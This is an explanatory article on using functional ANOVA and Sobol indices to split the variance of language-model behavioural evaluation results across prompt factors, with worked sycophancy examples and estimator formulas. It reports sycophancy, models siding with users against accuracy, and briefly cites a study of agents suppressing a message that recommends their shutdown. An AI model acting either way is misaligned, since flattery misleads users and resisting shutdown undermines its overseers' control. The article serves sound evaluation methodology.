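# Variance decomposition of behavioural evaluations of language models across prompt and context factors

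## What is varied and what is measured in a behavioural evaluation?

A behavioural evaluation measures how often a language model does a particular thing, such as agreeing with a false claim, refusing a request or ignoring an instruction. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, scores the replies and reports a rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines behavioural methods as those that study a model through its inputs and outputs, and distinguishes them from methods that examine its internals. Researchers have used behavioural methods to study grammar, political orientation, social attitudes and safety risks.

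The rate depends on the model and on choices that testers make, often without much thought: how the prompt frames the question, who the user claims to be, the order of the answer options, whether the model must pick a letter or may write freely, the language, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). Variance decomposition is a family of statistical methods that divide the variation in a result among its possible sources. For a behavioural evaluation, it estimates how much of the variation in the rate comes from each factor, such as framing or the user's persona, and how much comes from particular combinations of factors.

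### The result as a function

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with the user at the expense of accuracy, by having a user press a false medical claim on a model. It varied the user's role (physician, nurse, medical student or layperson), the evidence the user cited (none, one fabricated source or several), when the false claim came (in the first message or after the model had already answered correctly), and whether the system prompt contained the right answer.

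Each of these four features is a *factor*, something about the setup that the tester can vary, and each value a factor can take is a *level*. User role, for example, has four levels. A *configuration* is one choice of level for every factor, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations here. The *items* are the 500 medical questions. Ping and colleagues ran every item in every configuration ten times on each of five models, for a total of 1.2 million trials. The ten repeated calls are *replicates*. An experiment that runs every possible configuration, as this one does, has a *full factorial design*.

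Replicates matter because a language model normally generates text by random draws, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This variation is called *sampling noise*, and it is large when there are few calls. If a model's true rate of sycophantic answers on some item is 0.27, ten calls will usually produce between one and five such answers. Testers sometimes set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this only hides the uncertainty, because the model then produces its most probable next word every time, even when another word is almost as probable.

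The scorer that turns each reply into a number also adds variation. It may be a person, a script that looks for the right string, or a second language model acting as judge. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) used two models to judge sycophancy with the same rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher scores than GPT-5. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge on 88 pilot conversations, and the judge's overall verdict matched the one that human annotators had settled on in 72.7% of them. Scoring can also depend on the prompt factors themselves. As *AfriSyCo* (2026) notes, phrasing can interact with rigid answer parsing, so a reworded prompt might change an answer's score without changing its substance.

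For a given model, all of this fits into one line:

$$Y = f(x_1, \dots, x_k;\; i,\; s) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score of a single call, $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the levels of the $k$ factors, $i$ is the item, $s$ is the scorer and $\varepsilon$ is sampling noise. The function $f$ gives the value that the average score approaches as the number of replicates grows. Messing uses a similar expression that adds temperature and the choice of model as factors. Averaging $Y$ over items and replicates gives one rate for each configuration.

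Two statistics do most of the work from here on. The *variance* of a result is its average squared distance from its mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\big[(Y - \mathrm{E}[Y])^2\big]$$

Statisticians prefer the variance to the range because variances from independent sources add up, and ranges don't in general. A *conditional average*, written $\mathrm{E}[Y \mid x_j = a]$, is the mean result when factor $j$ stays at level $a$ and everything else varies. For example, in trials where the user challenged an earlier answer, Ping and colleagues found sycophancy in 9.01% of responses to physicians and 5.05% of responses to laypeople. Each figure pools every kind of evidence, both system prompts, all the questions and all five models. The difference between them is therefore the average effect of claiming a medical degree across those conditions, and the effect in any one of them could be quite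 different.

An average also needs a weight for each level of a factor. If half of real users cite a source but only a tenth of the test's trials do, the conditional averages describe the test better than real use.

### How prompt sensitivity came to light

Researchers noticed early on that small changes to a prompt could change results a lot. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) lists studies from 2021 onwards that found effects from the choice, order and labels of the worked examples in the prompt, and from the phrasing of the instruction.

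In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts. They wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats with the same meaning but different separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering, then ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks under randomly chosen formats. They measured the *spread*, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. It reached 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B. On one task, changing only the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

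The typical spread was much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points over ten formats. That can still be enough to change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other model led by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. These were 2023 models, and in some recent tests wording has far less effect. In Messing's data, accuracy on a standard knowledge benchmark ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants.

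A spread shows that something in the prompt matters but not what, because two formats at opposite ends of the range usually differ in several features. Sclar and colleagues tried to separate the features by running 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks and grouping the accuracies by one feature at a time. In 43% of tasks, at least two choices of separator between a label and its text gave clearly different results, meaning that the middle halves of their accuracy distributions didn't overlap. For capitalisation, this happened in 3% of tasks. Yet changing only the capitalisation moved accuracy by ten points in the example above. The effect of capitals probably depends on the rest of the format and so has no consistent direction across formats.

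The spread has other weaknesses. It depends only on the two most extreme results, so it tends to grow as the tester tries more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would increase the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Chatterjee and colleagues object that a range of accuracies ignores changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that gives the same wrong answer under every prompt has a spread of zero, but so does a less stable model that gives a different wrong answer each time, because the accuracy of both is always zero.

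### One factor at a time

The obvious way to find the cause is to start from a standard prompt and change a single thing. An invented sycophancy test shows how this can go wrong. It has three factors, each with two levels, marked − and +:

- Framing (F): the user floats a false claim as a question (−) or states it with conviction (+).
- Persona (P): the user mentions no background (−) or claims to be an expert (+).
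- Order (O): the answer option that agrees with the user comes first (−) or last (+).

Each rate below is the fraction of answers that side with the user. We assume that there are enough items and replicates to ignore sampling noise, and we weight all eight configurations equally.

| F | P | O | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | 0.27 |
| − | − | + | 0.19 |
| − | + | − | 0.13 |
| − | + | + | 0.21 |
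| + | − | − | 0.31 |
| + | − | + | 0.23 |
| + | + | − | 0.49 |
| + | + | + | 0.57 |

Suppose the tester takes −−− as the standard prompt. Changing the framing alone moves the rate from 0.27 to 0.31, an effect of +0.04. Changing the persona alone has an effect of −0.14, and changing the order alone has an effect of −0.08. Framing looks like the least important of the three, and claimed expertise seems to make the model less sycophantic.

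Averaging over all eight cells reverses this and puts framing first. The tester missed it because framing has little effect when the user has no stated background and a large effect when the user claims expertise. This is an *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects leaves out. Adding up the three separate effects predicts a rate of 0.27 + 0.04 − 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.09 for +++, but the actual rate is 0.57.

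The answer also depends on which prompt the tester starts from. Switching one factor back from +++ lowers the result by 0.36 for framing, 0.34 for persona and 0.08 for order, so a second tester who used +++ as an equally reasonable standard prompt would rank framing first. The spread between the highest and lowest cells, 0.44, wouldn't have helped either. Both cells have the expert persona, so comparing them would suggest that persona has no effect.

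Statisticians have long criticised one-factor-at-a-time testing. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers that analysed mathematical models and found that about a third used it. Part of its appeal is that when only one input changes, any change in the output must come from that input. But this shows the input's effect only at the chosen baseline. The method also tests few of the possible combinations, covering just 11 of 1,024 configurations when there are ten two-level factors. It works well when the factors don't interact, but a tester who has used no other method can't know whether they do.

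The effects of two factors can also fail to add up in real evaluations. Kouzy and colleagues asked 14 models about cancer treatments in a 2 × 2 × 2 design, varying the type of treatment (standard or alternative), the slant of the user's questions (positive or negative) and whether the questions came in one conversation or separately. With positive questions about standard treatments, 8.7% of conversations were unsafe. Switching to alternative treatments raised this to 15.4%, and switching to negative questions raised it to 13.4%. If these effects added, about 20% of conversations with negative questions about alternative treatments would be unsafe. The actual figure was 1.6%, because a user who doubts an unproven therapy is right, and a model that agrees does no harm. Kouzy and colleagues expected this and built their main comparison on it. However, they found no significant interaction between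 conversation format and whether the user's belief fitted the evidence. A misguided belief multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by roughly three to four in both formats.

Ping and colleagues found that citing several fabricated sources could raise or lower sycophancy, depending on where the false claim appeared. The fake sources raised sycophancy from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came in the first message, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the claim challenged an earlier answer. The two rates measure slightly different events, since the challenge rate counts only cases where the model first answered correctly. Still, testing fake sources only in first messages would have led to the wrong conclusion about follow-up challenges.

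Single-factor designs remain common in sycophancy research. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion, grouped into eight dimensions such as confidence and expertise, on 42,000 factual questions. It varied one dimension at a time and reported the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy within each. Claimed expertise moved accuracy by at most 0.02. In Ping and colleagues' crossed design, claiming to be a physician multiplied the odds of sycophancy by 1.83 in opening messages and by 2.62 in follow-up challenges. The two studies used different questions, models and measures, so their designs may not explain the disagreement. But Seo and colleagues never combined expertise with confidence, so their result doesn't rule out that a confident expert sways a model more than the separate effects of the two traits would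 suggest.

### Two reasons to decompose

People want a decomposition for two different purposes, and the purpose affects which factors belong in the test.

One reason to vary factors is to find out what drives the behaviour. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied actions by AI agents that their users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the agent down. They argue that the rate of such actions is hard to interpret on its own. A model that resists shutdown might have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the researchers might have happened upon a prompt that could make it do almost anything. Varying whether the model faces a threat, and checking whether the rate changes, helps to distinguish these explanations. They varied 12 factors, including threats, conflicting goals and the calendar date. A full factorial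 design would need over seven million configurations for each scenario, so they sampled configurations at random.

The other purpose is to find out how far a score can be trusted. A score of 0.27 is correct for the −−− cell of the invented test, but other defensible setups would have given scores from 0.13 to 0.57. Messing argues that the usual error bars leave out this variation because they reflect the choice of items but not the choice of prompt and judge. Adding items shrinks the error bar without reducing the error from using a single prompt or judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included the choice of prompt and judge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends testing safety with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions and stating the response format beside every score.

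For the first purpose, the tester picks levels that matter in themselves, such as the presence or absence of a threat. For the second, the levels often represent a larger set. A paraphrase, for example, represents all the wordings another tester might have used, and the tester wants to know how much results vary across those wordings. Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices, which turn conditional averages into shares of variance, can serve either purpose, but the shares depend on which levels were tested and how they were weighted.

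## How do functional ANOVA and Sobol indices divide the variance?

Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) rewrites a function of several factors as the sum of an overall mean, a term for each factor, a term for each pair of factors, and so on. Sobol indices are the variances of these terms, expressed as shares of the total variance.

The function here, $f(x_1, \dots, x_k)$, gives the average rate in each configuration. For the invented sycophancy test, whose factors are framing (F), persona (P) and order (O), $f$ is the table of eight rates.

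### From averages to effects

The mean over all configurations comes first:

$$f_0 = \mathrm{E}[f]$$

In the invented test it is 0.30. The term for a single factor $j$ is the conditional average at each of its levels, minus the mean:

$$f_j(x_j) = \mathrm{E}[f \mid x_j] - f_0$$

The average rate is 0.40 across the four configurations in which the user states the claim with conviction and 0.20 across the four in which the user phrases it as a question. The overall mean is 0.30, so the framing term is +0.10 for conviction and −0.10 for a question. For persona, the averages are 0.35 (expert) and 0.25 (no background), so the terms are +0.05 and −0.05. For order, both averages are 0.30, so the term is zero.

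The term for a pair of factors starts from the average for each combination of their levels and subtracts the mean and the two single-factor terms:

$$f_{jl}(x_j, x_l) = \mathrm{E}[f \mid x_j, x_l] - f_j(x_j) - f_l(x_l) - f_0$$

For framing and persona, the calculation goes like this:

| F | P | Average rate | Mean plus single-factor terms | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | 0.23 | 0.15 | +0.08 |
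| − | + | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| + | − | 0.27 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| + | + | 0.53 | 0.45 | +0.08 |

The interaction between persona and order is +0.04 when the two have the same sign and −0.04 when they differ. Framing and order don't interact. The three-factor term is what remains in each cell after subtracting all the other terms, and here it is zero in every cell.

The same recipe covers any number of factors. For a set of factors $u$, take the average with those factors held fixed and subtract the terms of all the smaller sets inside $u$:

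$$f_u(x_u) = \mathrm{E}[f \mid x_u] - \sum_{v \subsetneq u} f_v(x_v)$$

If −1 and +1 stand for the two levels of each factor, the invented test becomes

$$f = 0.30 + 0.10F + 0.05P + 0.08FP + 0.04PO$$

For example, setting F = +1, P = −1 and O = −1 gives 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.31, as in the original table. A fitted regression usually leaves some error, but this decomposition matches every cell exactly because the highest-order term accounts for whatever the lower-order terms do not.

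### Why the variances add

Each term except the mean averages to zero over any one of its own factors. The framing term averages to zero because its two values, +0.10 and −0.10, cancel. The framing–persona term averages to zero over the framings within each persona, because the two framings give +0.08 and −0.08. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) proves this property for any number of factors.

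Expanding the square in the variance, $\mathrm{E}[(f - f_0)^2]$, gives the square of each term plus the products of different terms, and the variances add up only if those products average to zero. They do, because two different terms always differ in at least one factor. Take the framing term times the framing–persona term. Hold the framing fixed and average over persona: the framing term stays the same while the interaction averages to zero, so the product averages to zero too. Mathematicians call such terms *orthogonal*. *Information Geometry meets Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes each conditional average as an orthogonal projection, and the variances add for the same reason that the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest. The result is

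$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \mathrm{Var}(f_u)$$

This argument holds only if the factors are independent, meaning that the weights of one factor's levels are the same whatever levels the others take. Otherwise, averaging over persona with the framing held fixed would use different weights for each framing, and the interaction might no longer average to zero. The factors are independent in a full factorial design with equal weights, but they may not be in real conversations, for instance if experts are more likely to state their claims with conviction. When the factors are dependent, the variance also includes covariance terms, as *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) explains.

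### Factors with no natural order

To average over a factor, the decomposition needs only a weight for each level. It doesn't use the levels' numerical values or the distances between them, so it works for personas, languages and answer formats as well as for temperatures. The codes −1 and +1 are a convenience, and swapping them would change the signs of some coefficients but none of the variances.

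Suppose a test has three answer formats with average rates of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20. The mean is 0.30, the format term takes the values −0.10, +0.20 and −0.10, and its variance is 0.02. The mean and variance do not depend on the order in which the formats are listed, and each format keeps the same value. A straight-line regression on the formats coded 1, 2 and 3 in that order would have a slope of zero and would not detect the effect.

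Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used words as factor levels in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. Each prompt gave the start and end months of a conference, then asked the model for the end month of a second interval of the same length with a new starting month. For January, March and May, the right answer is July. The three months in the prompt are factors with twelve levels each. If only two of them are known, all twelve answers are equally likely, so the answer depends purely on a three-way interaction.

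Arora and colleagues decomposed the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally, so they used squared vector lengths where an analysis of behaviour would use squared rates. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the interaction between the first two months had its largest share of the variance around layer 15, and the share for the three-way interaction rose sharply around layers 17 and 18. Removing the two-month interaction at layers 15 to 17 greatly reduced the model's accuracy, as did removing the three-way interaction in later layers.

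### Where the method came from

Owen traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, which divided the variance of a result among sets of factors on a finite grid. Owen credits Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948) with extending the decomposition from grids to functions of continuous variables. Hoeffding was studying averages of a function over every possible selection of a few observations from a sample.

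The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol reached the same decomposition in 1969. Hoeffding's method starts from the whole function and takes averages, whereas Sobol built the function from a set of standard building blocks and grouped the blocks that involved the same variables.

Sobol (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, then gave a Monte Carlo algorithm for measuring how sensitive a function is to any group of its variables. An English translation followed in 1993. Sobol (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, called the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm the main breakthrough because it estimates the indices directly from function values.

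*Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) introduced the "total effect" index, which includes all of a factor's interactions. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) credits Homma and Saltelli with its first use, but Owen finds an equivalent quantity in Sobol's 1993 paper.

### The indices

The *first-order index* of factor $j$ is the variance of its conditional averages divided by the total variance:

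$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[f \mid x_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

It is the share of variance that the factor explains alone, averaged over the others. The *second-order index* of a pair is the share that belongs to their interaction:

$$S_{jl} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_{jl})}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[f \mid x_j, x_l])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} - S_j - S_l$$

Indices for larger sets follow the same pattern. The *total index* of factor $j$ adds up the shares of every term in which the factor appears. With $x_{-j}$ standing for all the factors except $j$, there are two equivalent ways to write it:

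$$T_j = \sum_{u \ni j} S_u = \frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-j})]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The expression on the right measures how much the rate varies as factor $j$ changes while every other factor stays fixed, with this variance averaged over all settings of the other factors.

In the invented test, each term equals plus or minus its coefficient equally often, so its variance is the coefficient squared.

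| Term | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0100 | 0.49 |
| P | 0.0025 | 0.12 |
| O | 0 | 0 |
| FP | 0.0064 | 0.31 |
| PO | 0.0016 | 0.08 |
| FO and FPO | 0 | 0 |
| All terms | 0.0205 | 1.00 |

The total index for framing is 0.49 + 0.31 = 0.80. Doing the same for the other factors gives:

| Factor | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Persona | 0.12 | 0.51 |
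| Order | 0 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.39 |

All the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. The first-order indices leave out the interactions, so their sum is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if there are no interactions. The missing 0.39 in the example is the combined share of FP and PO. Sobol also proved that the missing share is the error, as a fraction of the variance, from approximating $f$ with only the mean and the single-factor terms. A tester who published only the average effect of each factor would therefore leave out 39% of the variance between configurations.

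Total indices sum to at least 1, because they count each interaction once for every factor in it. The FP share, for example, is included in the totals for both framing and persona. Owen calls the sum of the total indices the *mean dimension*. It is the average number of factors in a term, weighted by each term's share of the variance. A mean dimension of 1.39 indicates that most of the variation comes from single factors, with a good deal from pairs.

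The total indices overlap, so they don't divide the variance into separate portions. It would be wrong to say that framing causes 80% of the variance and persona another 51%.

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of factors. Three factors have 7 terms besides the mean, ten have 1,023, and the twelve factors that Järviniemi and colleagues varied have 4,095. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, therefore recommend computing just the first-order and total indices, or 20 numbers for ten factors. They call this summary good but not exhaustive. A large gap between a factor's two indices shows that it interacts with other factors, but not which ones.

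Analysts can also compute an index for a group of factors. Framing and persona both describe what the user writes, while order describes the layout of the question. The user's message alone explains 0.49 + 0.12 + 0.31 = 0.92 of the variance, and the remaining 0.08 comes from an interaction between the message and the layout. With grouping, analysts can measure how much formatting matters overall, for example, without computing a separate index for every formatting choice.

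### What the total index adds

One-factor-at-a-time changes make the relation between the two indices easier to see. For each factor, the table below gives the change in the sycophancy rate when that factor goes from − to +, at each of the four settings of the other two.

| Factor | Changes in the four settings | Average change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.04, +0.04, +0.36, +0.36 | +0.20 | 0.0656 |
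| Persona | −0.14, +0.02, +0.18, +0.34 | +0.10 | 0.0420 |
| Order | −0.08, +0.08, −0.08, +0.08 | 0 | 0.0064 |

For a two-level factor with equal weights, the first-order variance is a quarter of the *square of the average* change. For framing, this is 0.20² / 4 = 0.0100. The total-effect variance is a quarter of the *average of the squared* changes, or 0.0656 / 4 = 0.0164 for framing. Dividing this by the overall variance of 0.0205 gives a total index of 0.80. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the average but not in the average of squares, so the order factor can have a first-order index of zero and a total index of 0.08.

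This is a special case of a formula in Sobol's 2001 paper:

$$T_j = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Here $x'$ is a copy of configuration $x$ with the level of factor $j$ redrawn and all other levels unchanged. With two equally likely levels, the redraw changes the level only half the time, so the factor of one half becomes one quarter. The total index is thus a one-factor-at-a-time test that starts from every possible baseline instead of one. Pick-freeze estimators use this by comparing runs that share some factor levels and differ in others.

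A factor can affect the output far more than its first-order index suggests. Saltelli and colleagues give an example in which the output is a sum of four products, each a random weight with a nonzero mean times a random variable with a mean of zero. All four weights have first-order indices of zero, because changing a weight doesn't change the average output when its variable averages zero. Yet the largest weight has a total index of 0.578, because it controls how strongly its variable moves the output, an effect the first-order index doesn't measure.

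### Which factors to pin down and which to fix

Saltelli and colleagues warn that different sensitivity measures can rank the same factors differently, so analysts should define "important" before choosing a measure. They match each index to a task.

*Factor prioritisation* means choosing which uncertain factor to learn about first. Suppose a tester wants to predict the sycophancy rate in a particular product, where one configuration applies but the tester doesn't know which. The tester can investigate one factor, perhaps by reading chat logs. The best choice is the one expected to remove the most variance, and that is the factor with the largest first-order index, since

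$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f) - \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_j)]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Learning the framing would reduce the variance from 0.0205 to an average of 0.0105, a reduction of 49%. The actual remaining variance depends on which framing the tester discovers. It is 0.0025 if users phrase their claims as questions and 0.0185 if they state them with conviction.

Learning a factor's value can increase the variance. If we learned that users claim no background, the variance would fall to 0.0020, but if we learned that they claim expertise, it would rise to 0.0340, because framing has such a large effect on how the model treats experts. Saltelli and colleagues therefore describe prioritisation as a gamble. The first-order index identifies the factor whose value, once learned, is expected to reduce the variance most.

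*Factor fixing* means choosing which factors to hold at one level, usually to save effort. A factor chosen for fixing should have a total index $T_j$ near zero. If $T_j$ is exactly zero, the average of $\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-j})$ is zero. Since a variance can't be negative, this conditional variance must be zero in every setting of the other factors, so changing factor $j$ never changes the rate.

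A first-order index of zero provides no such guarantee. The order of the answer options, for example, barely affects the overall average but strongly affects conclusions about persona. A tester who looked only at first-order indices would fix the order and might always put the agreeing option first. Claiming expertise would then appear to raise the average sycophancy rate only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.31. With the agreeing option last, the same claim raises the rate from 0.21 to 0.39.

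Sobol worked out how much accuracy is lost when a factor is fixed at one level. The error is the average squared difference between the true function and the version with the factor fixed, divided by the total variance. It is never smaller than the factor's total index. If the analyst picks the level at random, there is at least a 50% chance that the error is less than three times the total index. In the invented test, fixing the order leaves half the cells correct and puts the other half off by 0.08, so the error is 0.16, twice the total index.

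The tester's purpose determines how close to zero is close enough. An error of eight percentage points in half the cells might be acceptable in a rough survey of risks, but it could easily reverse a comparison between two models whose rates are five points apart.

### The Walsh–Fourier expansion for two-level factors

The formula with coefficients 0.10, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.04 has another name in computer science, where it is a *Walsh–Fourier expansion*. It applies when every factor has two levels of equal weight, coded −1 and +1:

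$$f(x) = \sum_{u} c_u \prod_{j \in u} x_j, \qquad c_u = \mathrm{E}\Big[f(x) \prod_{j \in u} x_j\Big]$$

Each coefficient is the average of the rates after multiplying them by +1 or −1. To find the coefficient for FP, add the four rates in which framing and persona have the same sign, subtract the other four and divide by eight. This gives 0.64 / 8 = 0.08. The products of codes are called *parity functions*, because their sign depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. A parity function always squares to 1, so the Sobol index of any set of factors is a ratio of squared coefficients:

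$$S_u = \frac{c_u^2}{\sum_{v \neq \varnothing} c_v^2}$$

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, prove a similar result for methods that score options on several criteria. Their formula includes an extra multiplier of 1/3 for each variable in the set because their variables are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Rescaled to run from −1 to +1, such a variable has an average square of 1/3. A two-level prompt factor coded as −1 and +1 has an average square of 1, so its formula doesn't include the 1/3.

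Factors with more than two levels need the full functional ANOVA, since a single coefficient can't describe the effects of, for example, four user roles. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) calls this the "generalized Walsh expansion" and credits it to Hoeffding. Each term depends only on its own variables and averages to zero over any one of them. Only one expansion meets both conditions, so starting from parity functions or from conditional averages gives the same variance shares.

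### Sums of squares and eta-squared

Most published studies of prompt effects use classical ANOVA or related regression models and don't mention Sobol indices. In a *balanced* design, which has the same number of calls in every configuration, converting between ANOVA results and Sobol indices is straightforward.

Suppose a tester makes 100 calls in each of the eight configurations, scores each reply 1 if it sides with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and gets exactly the rates in the original table. Classical ANOVA measures each factor by its *sum of squares*. For framing, the tester takes the average score at each call's level of framing, subtracts the overall mean and squares the difference. The sum of squares is the total over all 800 calls. Every difference is +0.10 or −0.10, so the sum is 800 × 0.01 = 8. In general, each sum of squares is the number of calls times the variance of the corresponding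 functional ANOVA term.

*Eta-squared* is a sum of squares divided by a total, so its value depends on which total is used. The table below shows the result of dividing by the variation between configurations and by the variation between individual calls.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share of variation between configurations | Share of variation between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8.00 | 0.49 | 0.048 |
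| P | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FP | 5.12 | 0.31 | 0.030 |
| PO | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Residual | 151.60 | – | 0.902 |
| Total | 168.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

If the data are average rates for each configuration, eta-squared is the first-order Sobol index for a single factor and the interaction's Sobol index for an interaction. Classical ANOVA tables don't usually include total indices, but a reader can calculate a factor's total index by adding the variances in the rows that contain it and dividing by the total variance. For framing, this is (8.00 + 5.12) / 16.40 = 0.80.

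If the data are individual calls, eta-squared for framing falls from 0.49 to 0.048, although the experiment and the effect are the same. It falls because the residual now contains the variation within each configuration, which comes from differences between items and from sampling noise. With yes-or-no scores, this variation is large unless the rates are close to 0 or 1. An eta-squared of 0.05 in one study and 0.5 in another might therefore describe equally strong effects of framing.

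Many software packages report *partial eta-squared* instead, which divides a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus the residual sum of squares. For framing, it is 8.00 / 159.60 = 0.050. This denominator leaves out the other factors, so the partial values don't add up to 1 and aren't Sobol indices.

Eta-squared is also called the *correlation ratio*, which *Sample–based Estimation of Correlation Ratio with Polynomial Approximation* (2007) describes as closely related to Sobol indices. *Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples* explains that a first-order index measures how well a curve through the conditional averages predicts the output. For a categorical factor, the curve is just one average per level, and the index equals the R² from a regression with an indicator variable for each level.

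These identities require a balanced design and observed rates that equal the true ones. When some configurations have more calls than others, the sums of squares for different factors can overlap, and their values may depend on the sequence in which the software removes the factors. Even in a balanced design, 100 real calls per configuration would rarely give a sum of squares of exactly zero for the order factor, because sampling noise adds a little to every row.

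## Which estimators work for prompt and context factors?

The invented sycophancy test has only eight configurations, so a tester can measure all eight rates and calculate the indices directly. A test with a dozen factors can have millions of configurations, so the tester has to run some of them and estimate the indices.

Below, a *run* means measuring the rate in one configuration, which usually takes many model calls. The worked examples leave out sampling noise, which needs a separate correction.

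### Running every configuration

A full factorial design gives exact indices, including those for every interaction, for the chosen levels and weights. The tester can also reuse the results with different weights. Suppose only a tenth of users in the chat logs claim expertise. The tester can then give the expert persona a weight of 0.1 and recalculate the indices from the same eight rates. The first-order index of framing falls from 0.49 to 0.21, and that of option order rises from 0 to 0.17.

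Factorial designs can include unordered factors without special treatment, which is one reason Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) recommend them in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*. Agent-based models are simulations in which many simple agents interact. Researchers who test them often vary only the numerical parameters, because most sensitivity methods are designed for numbers. Borgonovo and colleagues also treat alternative behavioural rules as factor levels. They tested the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of how organisations make decisions, with four two-level factors and six three-level ones, or 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 configurations. Outcomes in this simulation are partly random, so they averaged 100 repetitions of each configuration. The most important factor, whether the organisation ranks its problems by importance, was unordered, so an analysis of the numerical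 parameters alone would have missed it.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to how accurately a direction in a language model's activations picks out correct code. The six factors include the method of finding the direction, the benchmark and the model. The eta-squared values of all 63 terms add up to 100%, so they are Sobol indices if the design is balanced.

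The number of configurations is the main obstacle. Ten factors with four levels each have over a million.

### Pick-freeze sampling

For a pick-freeze estimator, the tester generates two tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows. Every row is a random configuration. For each factor $j$, the tester then makes a hybrid table, $A_B^{(j)}$, by copying $A$ and replacing column $j$ with the same column from $B$. One row of each table for the invented test might look like this:

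| Table | F | P | O | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | + | − | + | 0.23 |
| $B$ | − | + | − | 0.13 |
| $A$ with framing from $B$ | − | − | + | 0.19 |
| $A$ with persona from $B$ | + | + | + | 0.57 |
| $A$ with order from $B$ | + | − | − | 0.31 |

Software usually generates the entries as numbers between 0 and 1. To turn them into levels, the tester divides that range into one interval per level, each as wide as the level's weight. Four equally weighted user roles, for example, each get a quarter of the range.

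*Jansen's estimator* gives the total index by comparing $A$ with each hybrid:

$$\hat{T}_j = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(j)})_v\big]^2}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(f)}$$

Here $v$ is the row number. This is the formula from Sobol's 2001 paper, with the expectation replaced by an average over rows. In the row above, swapping the persona moves the rate from 0.23 to 0.57 and adds 0.34² / 2 = 0.058 to the persona sum, while swapping the framing adds 0.0008 to the framing sum. Over many rows, the averages settle near the true total-effect variances, which are 0.0105 for persona and 0.0164 for framing.

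*Saltelli's estimator* gives the first-order index:

$$\hat{S}_j = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} f(B)_v\big[f(A_B^{(j)})_v - f(A)_v\big]}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(f)}$$

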